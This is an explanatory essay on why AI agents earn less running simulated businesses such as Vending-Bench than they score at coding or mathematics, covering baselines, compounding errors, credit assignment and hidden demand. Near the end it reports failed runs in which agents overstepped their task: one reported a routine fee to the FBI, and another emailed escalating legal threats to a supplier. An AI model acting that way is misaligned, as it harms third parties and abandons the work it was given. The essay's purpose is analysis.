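# AI models running small businesses: why they lag behind coding and mathematics, and what the benchmarks show

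## What is being compared: checkable tasks and running a business

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now work for hours on a task without help, and they do this best in software engineering and mathematics. Since early 2025, several research groups have also put models in charge of small businesses, most of them simulated, such as a vending machine, an online store and a cross-border wholesaler. The model gets some starting money and typically runs the business for a simulated year. Its score is the money it has at the end. The best models turn a profit, but in some of these simulations they earn far less than people new to the trade, or a program following fixed rules, who start from the same position.

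FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks from the company Cognition, is a fairly typical coding test. As Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 describes it, each task gives the model a copy of an open-source project and a description of one problem, such as a bug in a networking library. The model looks through the files, changes some code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Then it hands in a patch, and a program runs tests on the patch that the model has never seen. A patch that breaks those tests fails, however elegant it is. (Part of the score also covers code quality, some of which another model judges.)

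Running a shop, by contrast, involves many small decisions each day. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine to run, and *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder successor from the same company, Andon Labs. A model might start the day by checking what sold and reading its email. If cola is running low, it could email a wholesaler, then haggle or search the internet for another supplier if the price is too high. It might also move crisps from storage into the machine, raise the price of water because the weather is warm, collect the cash, and decide whether to pay a customer who demands a refund. When the model ends the day, the simulation deducts a $2 fee.

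Nothing marks any of these choices as right or wrong. The cola may arrive in a few days or late, or the supplier may change the terms. Whether the new price of water was good depends on how many bottles would have sold at the old price, and the model never receives that figure.

### The machinery both kinds of work share

In both cases an *agent* does the work. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, uses a tool, receives the result and chooses again. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, reproduced by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), lists the tools for the vending machine as email, internet search, checking the balance, sending money, restocking, setting prices, viewing the inventory and collecting cash.

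A score in these tests reflects both the model and its harness. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), eight models each ran a simulated online store for a year under two harnesses. One was a bare loop with the store's 26 tools. The other, Hermes, added code execution, planning aids and a richer memory. Averaged over the eight models, final assets were 53% higher under Hermes. Qwen3.7-Max's final assets nearly tripled, while Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse.

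A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time. This limit is its *context window*, measured in tokens, which are word fragments. A year of shopkeeping produces far more text than fits, and so do some long coding sessions. The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the harness shortens or summarises the agent's history when the window fills up. In the bare-loop version of MerchantBench, the model gets a reminder at 160,000 tokens to write down what matters, and the harness then cuts the history to the latest 30,000. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, acknowledges that each compaction can drop details such as why an earlier fix failed. A shop agent could similarly lose the reason it stopped buying from a certain supplier. The announcement also describes a new arrangement in which the model keeps notes and can search its earlier windows.

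### Checkable and open-ended tasks

A *checkable task* is one whose result a program can quickly mark right or wrong. Code with tests is the standard example. A formal proof is another, because it is written in a language that a program can check line by line. An *open-ended task* has no single correct answer and no fixed end point, and its score depends on how good the outcome is.

The distinction matters for training as well as for testing. A developer with many checkable tasks can have a model attempt them many times, check every attempt, and adjust the model to make attempts like the ones that passed more likely. Developers can do so much of this training, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, because no person has to read the attempts.

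Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in their paper on *Business Arena*, a simulated marketplace for cross-border trade. They argue that coding benchmarks, even the long ones, have a correct answer and an environment that doesn't change on its own while the agent works. In a market, demand shifts and competitors change their prices whether or not the agent acts, and feedback comes late and mixes the effects of many decisions.

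A program can still check a simulated business in one sense, by reading its final bank balance. But it can't mark that balance as correct, or tell from it which of several thousand actions were good. Pan and colleagues make roughly this point when they say that single decisions are hard to judge but final profit measures their combined outcome.

Length is another variable, and a long task need not be open-ended. In ProgramBench, another test in Anthropic's system card, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must rebuild the source code from scratch. The work can run through five successive sessions, each with up to a million tokens of context, but it can be checked thoroughly, with more than 247,000 automatic tests across the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 passed 93% of the hidden tests by the fifth session. Many open-ended tasks, such as choosing a single price, are short.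 How much practice a model had in training at a given kind of work is a further variable, and it need not follow from any of the others.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

People who write about agents often call business simulations "long-horizon" tasks. A task's horizon is how long it runs, which can be measured in at least three ways.

The first is simulated time, usually 365 days. The simulation's designer chooses this number, and the choice can be almost arbitrary. In Business Arena, an episode has 30 operating days, which cover a whole year's festivals and seasons.

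The length of a run can also be measured in actions. In MerchantBench, models made between 660 and 7,257 tool calls on average over a simulated year, depending on the model and the harness. A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Runs take much less real time than the periods they simulate. Most runs of the original Vending-Bench, which stopped at 2,000 messages, finished in five to ten hours.

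Tasks can also be measured by the time a person would need. A "day-long" software task usually means one that would take a skilled engineer a day, though a model may finish sooner. Simulated businesses look much less extreme by this measure. Each person who ran the MerchantBench store finished the simulated year in five calendar days. The one person who tried the original Vending-Bench covered about 67 simulated days in five hours, a pace at which a full year would take about 27 hours. A simulated year therefore takes a person perhaps a working week, which is longer than a day-long coding task but not hundreds of times longer. Comparing "one day of coding" with "one year of business" mixes human working time with simulated time.

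### Where models stand in mathematics and coding

AI models now score near the maximum on the standard mathematics benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a collection of research-grade problems, up from 83.0% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, 2026). In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved all six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 42 out of 42 points when a gold medal required 29. Models have also begun working on unsolved problems. GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

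Models do nearly as well at coding. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems, taken from software projects, that human engineers confirmed were solvable, and Claude Opus 5 solves 96.0% of them. Developers have therefore been moving to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro and Claude Fable 5 scored 80%. Some coding benchmarks are harder, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which GPT-6 Astra scored only 57.9%.

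### Percentages, dollars and the need for a baseline

As of September 2026, the same GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 with an average balance of $15,515. That result can't be compared directly with 97.6% on FrontierMath, because a bank balance has no maximum. A percentage shows how far a model is from a perfect score, which is meaningful at least when someone has confirmed that the problems are solvable.

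Dividing each result by the starting money doesn't make the benchmarks much easier to compare. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into 31 times as much. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated online retailer, the best of 18 models multiplied its starting money about 14 times. The best combination of model and harness in MerchantBench multiplied its money about 20 times, and the best model in Business Arena 2.4 times. These multiples probably depend at least as much on how easy it is to make money in each simulated market as on the models' skill. Even the smallest would be a good return for a real shop, and none of them alone is evidence that models lag.

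To claim a lag one needs a *baseline*, meaning the result of a person, a fixed rule or an estimate for the same business. The choice makes a large difference:

| Simulation | Starting money | Best model's average | Baseline | Model as share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson | $500 | $2,218 | One novice: $844 | 263% |
| MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues | RMB 3,000 | RMB 59,460 | Three novices: RMB 217,610 | 27% |
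| MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues | RMB 3,000 | RMB 59,460 | Simple fixed rule: RMB 24,480 | 243% |
| Business Arena, Pan and colleagues | $80,000 | $188,488 | Best expert-designed rule: $436,195 | 43% |

The two MerchantBench rows describe the same model runs. The best model looks good compared with the simple rule but poor compared with three beginners.

The most direct baseline is the performance of people who played the same simulation, because percentage scores and dollar totals alone cannot show whether models are worse at business than at mathematics relative to people. Models now solve mathematics problems that most people could not begin, so losing to beginners at running a shop would indicate that their business ability lags behind. MerchantBench provides evidence of this lag. Its three human participants had never worked in e-commerce, yet they finished with more than three times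 the best model's assets. But three people playing once each is a small sample. They also used a dashboard made for humans and averaged 8,311 tool calls, against 1,366 for the best-earning model. Some of the gap may therefore come from effort rather than judgement, though the two may be hard to separate.

The Vending-Bench row suggests the opposite, but it is even weaker evidence because its human baseline is one person's single five-hour session. Backlund and Petersson also limited the models' runs by messages rather than simulated days, so the person and the models did not trade for the same length of simulated time. The person still beat every model's worst run, including that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best average, so the models may lag in reliability even by this baseline.

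Fixed rules are cheaper to run and easier to repeat, but what a comparison with one shows depends on how sophisticated the rule is. The MerchantBench rule is very simple: every day it drops products that have stopped selling or have supply trouble and fills the empty places from the daily market report. Six of the 16 combinations of model and harness finished below it. Beating such a simple rule proves little, but finishing below it is a bad sign, because routine diligence alone would have earned more.

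The leading Business Arena rule, by contrast, keeps running estimates of demand, revises them as sales come in, and uses them to set prices, advertising and orders together. It uses only information available to the agents, so its result proves that the extra money could be earned from that information, but not that an ordinary trader would have found it. The same people designed the strategies and the marketplace, and $436,195 is the best result from a library of strategies, while the model's figure is an average over ten runs. The 43% in the table should therefore be read as a measure of how much room the models have to improve, not as a comparison with a person.

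When nobody has played the full game and there is no rule to compare against, an estimate can stand in. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year. Such a figure is only as reliable as its assumptions. If the gap is several-fold, the estimate can support the claim that models make much less than they could, but it can't settle how a real person would have done.

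## Reasons to expect a model to do worse at running a business

If models do lag at running a shop, the cause might be how developers train them, the number of steps the job takes, or the market itself. But most of the proposed causes, such as late feedback, hidden demand and dishonest suppliers, make business hard for people too. A cause can explain why a model earns less than a human beginner only if it hurts the model more.

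### One score for a simulated year

Models may do worse at running a business because they have had far more useful practice at mathematics and coding. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train a model on the task. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and a program can rank solutions from worse to better. A code patch with tests meets most of these conditions. Wei uses a diet as an example of slow checking. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that is healthy. Opening a shop is closer to the diet, because its results are also slow to check.

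The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes the same idea in terms of practice. A model can practise a task if it can restart it, attempt it many times and receive a reward for its attempts. A simulated shop can be restarted and produces a score, but running it many times would be very expensive.

A simulated business yields far fewer scores per token than competition mathematics. A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, according to Andon Labs, and yields one score, the final balance. For AIME 2025, a set of competition problems for American high-school students, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists averages of 13,000 to 24,000 output tokens per problem for five leading models. If 80 million and 20,000 are typical, one simulated year uses roughly as many tokens as 4,000 attempts at a competition problem, each of which a program can mark.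 *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports only 8,450 tokens per AIME answer for Grok 4.20, a newer model, which would raise the ratio to about 9,500. The Vending-Bench figure seems high, since it works out at 10,000 tokens or more per message, but even a tenth of it would match 400 attempts at 20,000 tokens each.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) makes a similar point by comparing how much information a model gets from different kinds of training. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit, even if the task took a million tokens, and less if the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. A model learning to predict the next token of existing text gets roughly three bits per token. The essay cites the writer Steve Newman, who pointed out that a model practising on month-long projects would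 learn only one bit a month.

A simulated business can still be checked to some extent by its final bank balance, which, unlike a right-or-wrong mark, ranks attempts from worse to better. But developers lack feedback that is cheap, frequent and realistic all at once. They could make it more frequent by rewarding each week's change in funds, but an agent can improve that figure by letting its stock run down.

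Making a simulation realistic may be the harder problem. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), who simulate a software startup in *CEO-BENCH*, point out that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench and can reward an agent for promises no real supplier would believe. A model trained there at length might learn to make such promises. Training in a real shop would avoid this flaw, but a real shop can't be reset to repeat the same year 4,000 times.

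The argument also assumes that practice at mathematics and coding does little for shopkeeping. This seems to me the premise most open to doubt.

Reinforcement learning has often produced narrow skills. According to the Oxford essay, when DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, training on one game usually interfered with learning another. But language models start with broad knowledge from text, including a great deal about how shops work, and an agent that can write code can use that skill to forecast sales.

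### Errors that end the job

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent must get all n steps of a task right, and gets each one right with independent probability p, its chance of success is p^n. Over 1,000 steps, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts if p = 0.99, and 37% of the time if p = 0.999.

A typical SWE-bench Pro task takes about 75 turns and Vending-Bench 2 takes about 2,000, according to slides from the Andon Labs talk that AI Engineer reproduced. An agent that gets each turn right 99.9% of the time would have a 93% chance of finishing the coding task without a mistake, but only a 14% chance of finishing the year-long Vending-Bench 2 run without one. A model could therefore look excellent at coding and poor at running a shop even if it was equally reliable at each step in both.

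Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round. The number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer, so a lag caused by accumulating errors could close quickly.

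In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. This model fitted METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, fairly well. The research organisation had published them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Under Ord's model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to stick to tasks about a seventieth as long as its half-life. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

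Ord dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because Hamilton (2026) had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve's parameter k is 1 if the risk of failure stays constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as its half-life, an agent would succeed 0.1% of the time if the risk were constant and about 6% of the time with k = 0.6. A person with the same half-life and k = 0.37 would succeed about 20% of the time.

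Even this doesn't establish that the risk falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same kind of curve can arise when the risk is constant within each task but higher for some tasks than others. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. An agent would then complete 63% of ten-minute tasks. It would complete 47% of twenty-minute tasks, more than the 39% expected if all tasks carried the same constant risk, because the easy tasks make up a larger share of the successes as tasks get longer.

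Zhao also gave two open reasoning models the same step-by-step problems at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of the drop. So a long task may be harder from the start, as well as having more steps where the model can fail.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right. But when they answered without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without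 a mistake.

Accuracy on single turns also fell as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the model's history. Even when all of those answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Wrong answers in the history also lowered the accuracy of larger models, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

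In another test, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All three models date from 2025, and most leading agents now reason before they act, so a spiral of repeated errors probably explains less of any lag than it once did.

Later work still finds that models do worse as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs across 36 combinations of model and task. A curve of the p^n type fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed.

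It is doubtful how much of this applies to a shop. One wrong addition spoils a running total, but an agent that charges too little for water on Monday loses a few dollars and can raise the price on Tuesday. Some business errors are fatal, since Vending-Bench 2 ends a run if the agent fails to pay its daily fee for more than ten days in a row, but it usually takes one enormous mistake or many ordinary ones to reach that point. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, accordingly treats the independent compounding of errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence hasn't confirmed.

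### Errors that slow growth

Recoverable errors can still be costly if the agent reinvests its profits. Suppose a good shopkeeper and a model each start with $500, and the shopkeeper's money grows by 2% a week while the model's grows by 1%. After 52 weeks, the shopkeeper has $1,400 (500 × 1.02^52) and the model has $839 (500 × 1.01^52). The model finishes with 40% less, even though it never came close to bankruptcy and did almost as well as the shopkeeper in any one week.

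Compounding losses fit a profitable but disappointing year better than p^n, the chance of getting n steps right in a row. But a vending machine has limited space. Once the agent can afford to keep it full of the best products, it can't invest extra cash in more stock, so weekly losses add up instead of multiplying. Compounding can continue for longer in an online store that can keep adding products.

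### Working out which decision made the money

An agent that finishes the year with $9,000 has taken several thousand actions, some good and some bad. Working out how much each contributed to the result is called *credit assignment*. Zhang (2026) explains in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that simple training methods skip this step and apply the final reward equally to every token in the attempt, so a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. This can still work with enough attempts, because good actions turn up more often in good runs, but averaging helps much less when a developer can run only a few.

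Mathematics is easier to judge because a checker can often mark the steps as well as the answer, by seeing whether each line of algebra follows from the one before. Nobody can judge an email to a new wholesaler this way, because whether it was a good move depends on the reply.

Zhang also separates bad decisions from missing information. If a supplier goes out of business the week after an agent orders from it, the order may still have been sensible. An agent might also lose money on purpose for a few days to learn how customers respond to a higher price. Training based only on outcomes can penalize both choices, and Zhang finds that most current methods don't explicitly make the distinction.

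Sometimes the records can't even show whether an action helped or hurt, as Zhang proves with a small probability model. In a shop, for example, an agent might raise its prices on exactly the days when there is a festival nearby, keep records that don't mention festivals, and take in $100 every day. The higher price may have driven away customers whom the festival crowd replaced, or the festival may have kept the regulars away while the higher price made up for the lost sales. The records would be the same in both cases.

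In a simulation, a developer can save the state, try another price and compare the results. But each comparison uses more tokens, and it is valid only if the simulation restores everything that affects the outcome.

Coding weakens this argument. According to Zhang, a typical SWE-bench attempt takes 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, with a reward only at the end, yet models became good at coding. A year of shopkeeping has many more turns, which may make learning harder, but a single reward at the end clearly doesn't make it impossible.

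Researchers are also finding ways to train models more effectively with that reward. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model cites the turns it considers critical when it compacts its history into a summary. The method then compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same problem and gives more weight to those that seem to have mattered. It beat strong alternatives on search and research questions, but those tasks are much shorter than running a business for a year, and the model may be less reliable at identifying which turns mattered in a noisy market.

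If an agent running a shop raises a price, changes supplier and moves products around in the same week, it can't easily tell which change affected sales. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and noticed that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for information. They read only a few dozen transcripts, in early 2025, so this is weak evidence about current models.

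The delay before feedback also varies a lot between simulations. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), another startup simulation, notes that a pricing mistake in Vending-Bench shows up in the next day's sales. In CEO-Bench, research takes days to weeks to pay off, and the effects of poor quality appear later, when customers cancel. If delay is an important cause, models should do relatively worse in the startup simulations than in Vending-Bench.

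### Customers who leave without buying

Sales figures record what customers bought, which can be less than they wanted. The newsvendor problem, a standard problem in operations research, shows how this can cost a business money.

A shop buys sandwiches in the morning for $2 each, sells them for $6, and throws away whatever is left at night. Daily demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 6 to 15. Each sandwich too few costs the shop $4 in lost profit, and each one too many costs $2. The rule is to order the smallest quantity Q for which

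P(demand ≤ Q) ≥ cost of one too few / (cost of one too few + cost of one too many).

Here the right-hand side is 4/6, or 0.67. Demand is at most 11 on 60% of days and at most 12 on 70%, so the shop should order 12. The expected profit on each extra sandwich gives the same answer. The twelfth sells on 40% of days, so it earns an average of 0.4 × $4 − 0.6 × $2 = $0.40. The thirteenth would sell on 30% of days and lose an average of $0.20.

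Now suppose an agent has been ordering 8:

| Daily order | Average sold | Average thrown away | Average unmet demand | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 2.8 | $30.20 |
| 12 | 9.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 | $35.40 |

The accounts omit the unmet demand, so the agent sees only that it sells almost everything and wastes very little, which looks like good management. If it treats its sales as demand, demand will appear to be 6 sandwiches on a tenth of days, 7 on another tenth and 8 on the rest. With those figures, the formula gives an order of 8. The agent can repeat this mistake all year, at a cost of about $1,900, while its records keep appearing to support the decision.

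An agent that sells out can't see how many more sales it would have made. It can find out by ordering too many for a while and seeing how many sell, but this costs money at first, and the waste is more visible than the missed sales were. Pricing is difficult for the same reason, since an agent that has only ever charged $6 doesn't know how many people would have paid $7. Overordering is less of a problem for a vending machine than for a sandwich counter, because unsold cola keeps. The extra stock mainly ties up cash and takes up space.

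The formula is in textbooks, current models can do the arithmetic, and an agent with access to code can estimate demand from the days when it didn't sell out. The leading fixed rule in Business Arena, which beat every model, also uses running estimates of demand. If hidden demand makes models lag, the likely reason is that they either don't experiment or stop too soon.

### Suppliers and clients who bargain or cheat

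A model running a business may have to deal with suppliers who try to mislead it, while a model writing code gets compiler errors that can be unhelpful but aren't meant to deceive. Suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 may quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can. Small concessions to them matter because profit is only part of the price. If an agent sells water for $2.50 a bottle and pays $1.80 when it could have paid $1.50, its costs are 20% higher and its profit is 30% lower.

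A model might be worse than a person at running a business because developers train chat models to be helpful to whoever is writing to them. This could make the model too helpful to a supplier who emails it, though that is conjecture. Memory is another possible weakness. In YC-Bench, about a third of the clients are dishonest. They offer good money, but once the agent accepts a contract, the work grows until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its own repeated failures, and it sees only its latest 20 turns and any notes it has written. He et al. attribute 47% of bankruptcies to these clients.

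However, a model can easily write down a list of clients to avoid, so a small change in instructions might remove much of this disadvantage. Counterparties can also raise a model's score. If a language model plays the supplier and believes implausible promises, a persuasive agent may get better prices than any real shopkeeper could.

### Markets that change during the year

Unlike most coding tasks, a market changes while the agent works. Suppliers may close, and customers' habits change with the seasons. CEO-Bench adds economic cycles, drifting preferences and competitors that raise customers' expectations.

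Noticing a change in demand takes time. Suppose a shop sells ten bottles a day on average, with random variation of about three either way. If demand falls by a fifth, the drop becomes clear only after about ten days of sales. An agent that reacts sooner will often be responding to random variation, and one that averages over the whole year so far will react far too late.

Human shopkeepers have the same statistical problem, but a model may have another. Its weights normally stay fixed during a run, so it can learn about its market only through its notes and the text in its context window. In July, it may still be basing orders on a note from March that says a product sells badly. People can also hold on to outdated beliefs, and a fixed rule adapts even less than a model unless its designer built in a way to update it.

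Changing conditions also can't explain a large shortfall in earlier simulations such as Vending-Bench, which Chen, Narasimhan and Liu describe as largely stable.

### What each explanation predicts

Any of these explanations could account for a low score in a difficult market. Tests that change one factor are more informative, especially if they also measure how much the same change helps a person or a fixed rule. Several causes may operate at once, so if removing one closes only part of the gap, that is still evidence that it contributes.

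| Proposed cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training signal | Business training raises scores, and removing it, as happened with one Claude model, lowers them | Scores rise just as fast without any business training |
| Errors that end the job | Some runs collapse while others do well, and collapses become more common as runs get longer | Nearly all runs stay solvent but earn too little |
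| Errors that slow growth | Runs finish solvent and fall further behind a good baseline month by month | The whole gap comes from a few disasters |
| Poor credit assignment | Agents repeat costly decisions, and quicker or separate feedback on each decision helps | Agents do no better when told what each decision earned |
| Hidden demand | Agents often sell out without ordering more, and revealing missed sales raises profit | Agents experiment with orders and prices but still lag |
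| Bargaining and cheating | Agents pay too much, and honest suppliers with fixed prices narrow the gap | The gap is as large with a fixed price list |
| Changing markets | Agents keep up at first and fall behind after a change | The gap is as large in a stable market |

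## Vending-Bench: one simulated vending machine for one year

Vending-Bench was one of the first tests in which a language model ran a business for months of simulated time. Petersson, one of its two designers, said in a 2026 talk that most benchmarks in 2024 consisted of single questions, while he and his co-founder wanted to test models on very long tasks. They doubted that a model could run any business, so they picked a very simple one.

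In the original Vending-Bench, published in February 2025, many runs collapsed because of misunderstandings that a person could have cleared up quickly. In Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025, the leading models keep trading all year but earn much less than the designers think possible.

### The original simulation

The agent started with $500 and a machine with twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones. For physical jobs, such as filling the machine, it gave written instructions to a second agent, which stood in for a human or robot helper. Each tool call moved the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The agent could also skip to the next morning, when the simulation notified it of sales and any new email.

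To buy stock, the agent had to find a wholesaler's email address and write to it. If the address belonged to a real company, the simulation looked up what that company sells and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write a reply overnight. The agent then ordered by email, giving the products, quantities, delivery address and account number to charge. The goods reached its storage a few days later.

The simulation computed each day's sales separately for each product. GPT-4o supplied three numbers per product: the number sold on an ordinary day at a normal price (base sales), that normal price (the reference price), and how strongly customers react to price changes (the elasticity). Backlund and Petersson describe the calculation in words. The simplest formula that fits their description is

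units sold = base sales × [1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price] × weekday × month × weather × variety + noise.

An elasticity of −1.5 means that a price 10% above the reference price cuts sales by 15%. The next four terms are multipliers. The variety multiplier is highest when the machine offers a good range of products, and it can cut sales by up to half if there are too many. The simulation then rounds the result and limits it to the number of items in the machine.

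In an example with made-up values, a soft drink has base sales of 8 cans, a reference price of $2.00 and an elasticity of −1.5. The agent charges $2.50, which is 25% above the reference price, so sales fall by 37.5%, to 5. On a sunny Saturday in June, multipliers of 1.3 for the weekday, 1.1 for the month, 1.1 for the weather and 0.9 for variety raise sales to 5 × 1.3 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.9 ≈ 7.1. If random noise then subtracts 0.4, the result rounds to 7 cans. If the machine holds only 4, customers buy 4, and the agent isn't told that 3 more would have sold.

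An agent that knew this formula could calculate the most profitable price. On an otherwise ordinary day, it would sell about 8 cans at $2.00 or 5 at $2.50. Sales fall by 6 cans a day for each extra dollar and reach zero at $3.33. The most profitable price is halfway between $3.33 and what the agent paid for the can. A can that cost $1.50 should sell for $2.42, which earns $5.04 a day. A can that cost $1.00 should sell for $2.17, which earns $8.17 a day. Cutting the purchase price by a third raises profit by 62%, so profit in this simulation depends heavily on finding cheap suppliers.

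### First results

Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each. The score was net worth: cash, plus money still in the machine, plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. Some of the results were:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Average day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
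| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (end of session) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |

Four of the nine models finished, on average, with less than the $500 they started with. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained money in three of its five runs but sold nothing in its worst one. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572 because of a single good run, while its other four failed within a few days.

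Net worth included unsold stock, which made the leading models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, look better than they were. Only one of their ten runs ended with more than $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, even though plenty was already in storage.

The one human player had five hours and the same tools as the models. They haggled over prices, bought a wide variety of products to see what sold, and searched for sales statistics. Sonnet identified that sales were higher on some days of the week, but the human player missed this.

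Since the models' runs ended after 2,000 messages, profit per simulated day is a fairer comparison than net worth. The person made about $5.10 a day. Based on the averages, a typical o3-mini run lasted about 107 days and made $3.80 a day, so o3-mini's higher total came from trading for longer. Sonnet made roughly $14 a day and leads on both measures. These figures are rough and a little unfair to the person, because the slow first weeks make up more of a short run.

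Backlund and Petersson also varied the starting conditions for GPT-4o mini. When it started with only $100, it sold far fewer items. A daily fee of $5 ended every run before day 100. Removing the fee didn't raise sales, because the model often got stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day.

### How runs fell apart

The failed runs usually began with the same small mistake. On the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's confirmation email, the agent assumed that the goods had come and told its helper to fill the machine. Deliveries could arrive later in the day, and if the goods were not there yet, the helper reported an error. The agent could have waited a few hours or checked its storage again, but it treated the error as a crisis.

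In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model wrongly concluded that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It looked for a support team that didn't exist and then announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, the model reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Prompted to continue, it replied that "the business is dead", although it still had $476.

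Other models made much the same mistake and then failed in different ways. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing its tool calls as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed him daily threats of legal action, with a notice period that shrank from 30 days to one second. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run recovered. After more than 800 messages of almost no useful work, the model noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock, and it began to sell again.

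These collapses match the prediction that some runs fail completely while others do well, but they don't fit the simple p^n model, in which any wrong step ruins the task. The first wrong step did no harm by itself, and the damage came from the hundreds of steps that followed because the agent never checked its first assumption. An agent that reviews its assumptions could therefore avoid most of these failures even if it made just as many mistakes.

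Full memory doesn't seem to have caused the models to stop making sales. They could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history, and Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after it reached that limit. Across the nine models, the day memory filled up was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the day sales stopped, and a larger memory didn't help GPT-4o mini.

### What changed in Vending-Bench 2

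The second version keeps the $500 starting balance, the $2 daily fee and the single machine, which now stands outdoors in San Francisco. A run lasts a full simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt by missing the fee for more than ten days in a row. An agent that does nothing now goes bankrupt, because $500 covers only 250 days of fees. The agent also has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

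Andon Labs based most of the other changes on its experience with real vending machines. Besides honest suppliers who bargain hard, the agent may now meet others who overcharge or change the deal after winning its business. Even a reliable supplier may deliver late or go out of business, so an agent needs spare stock and a second source. Unhappy customers may demand refunds at any time.

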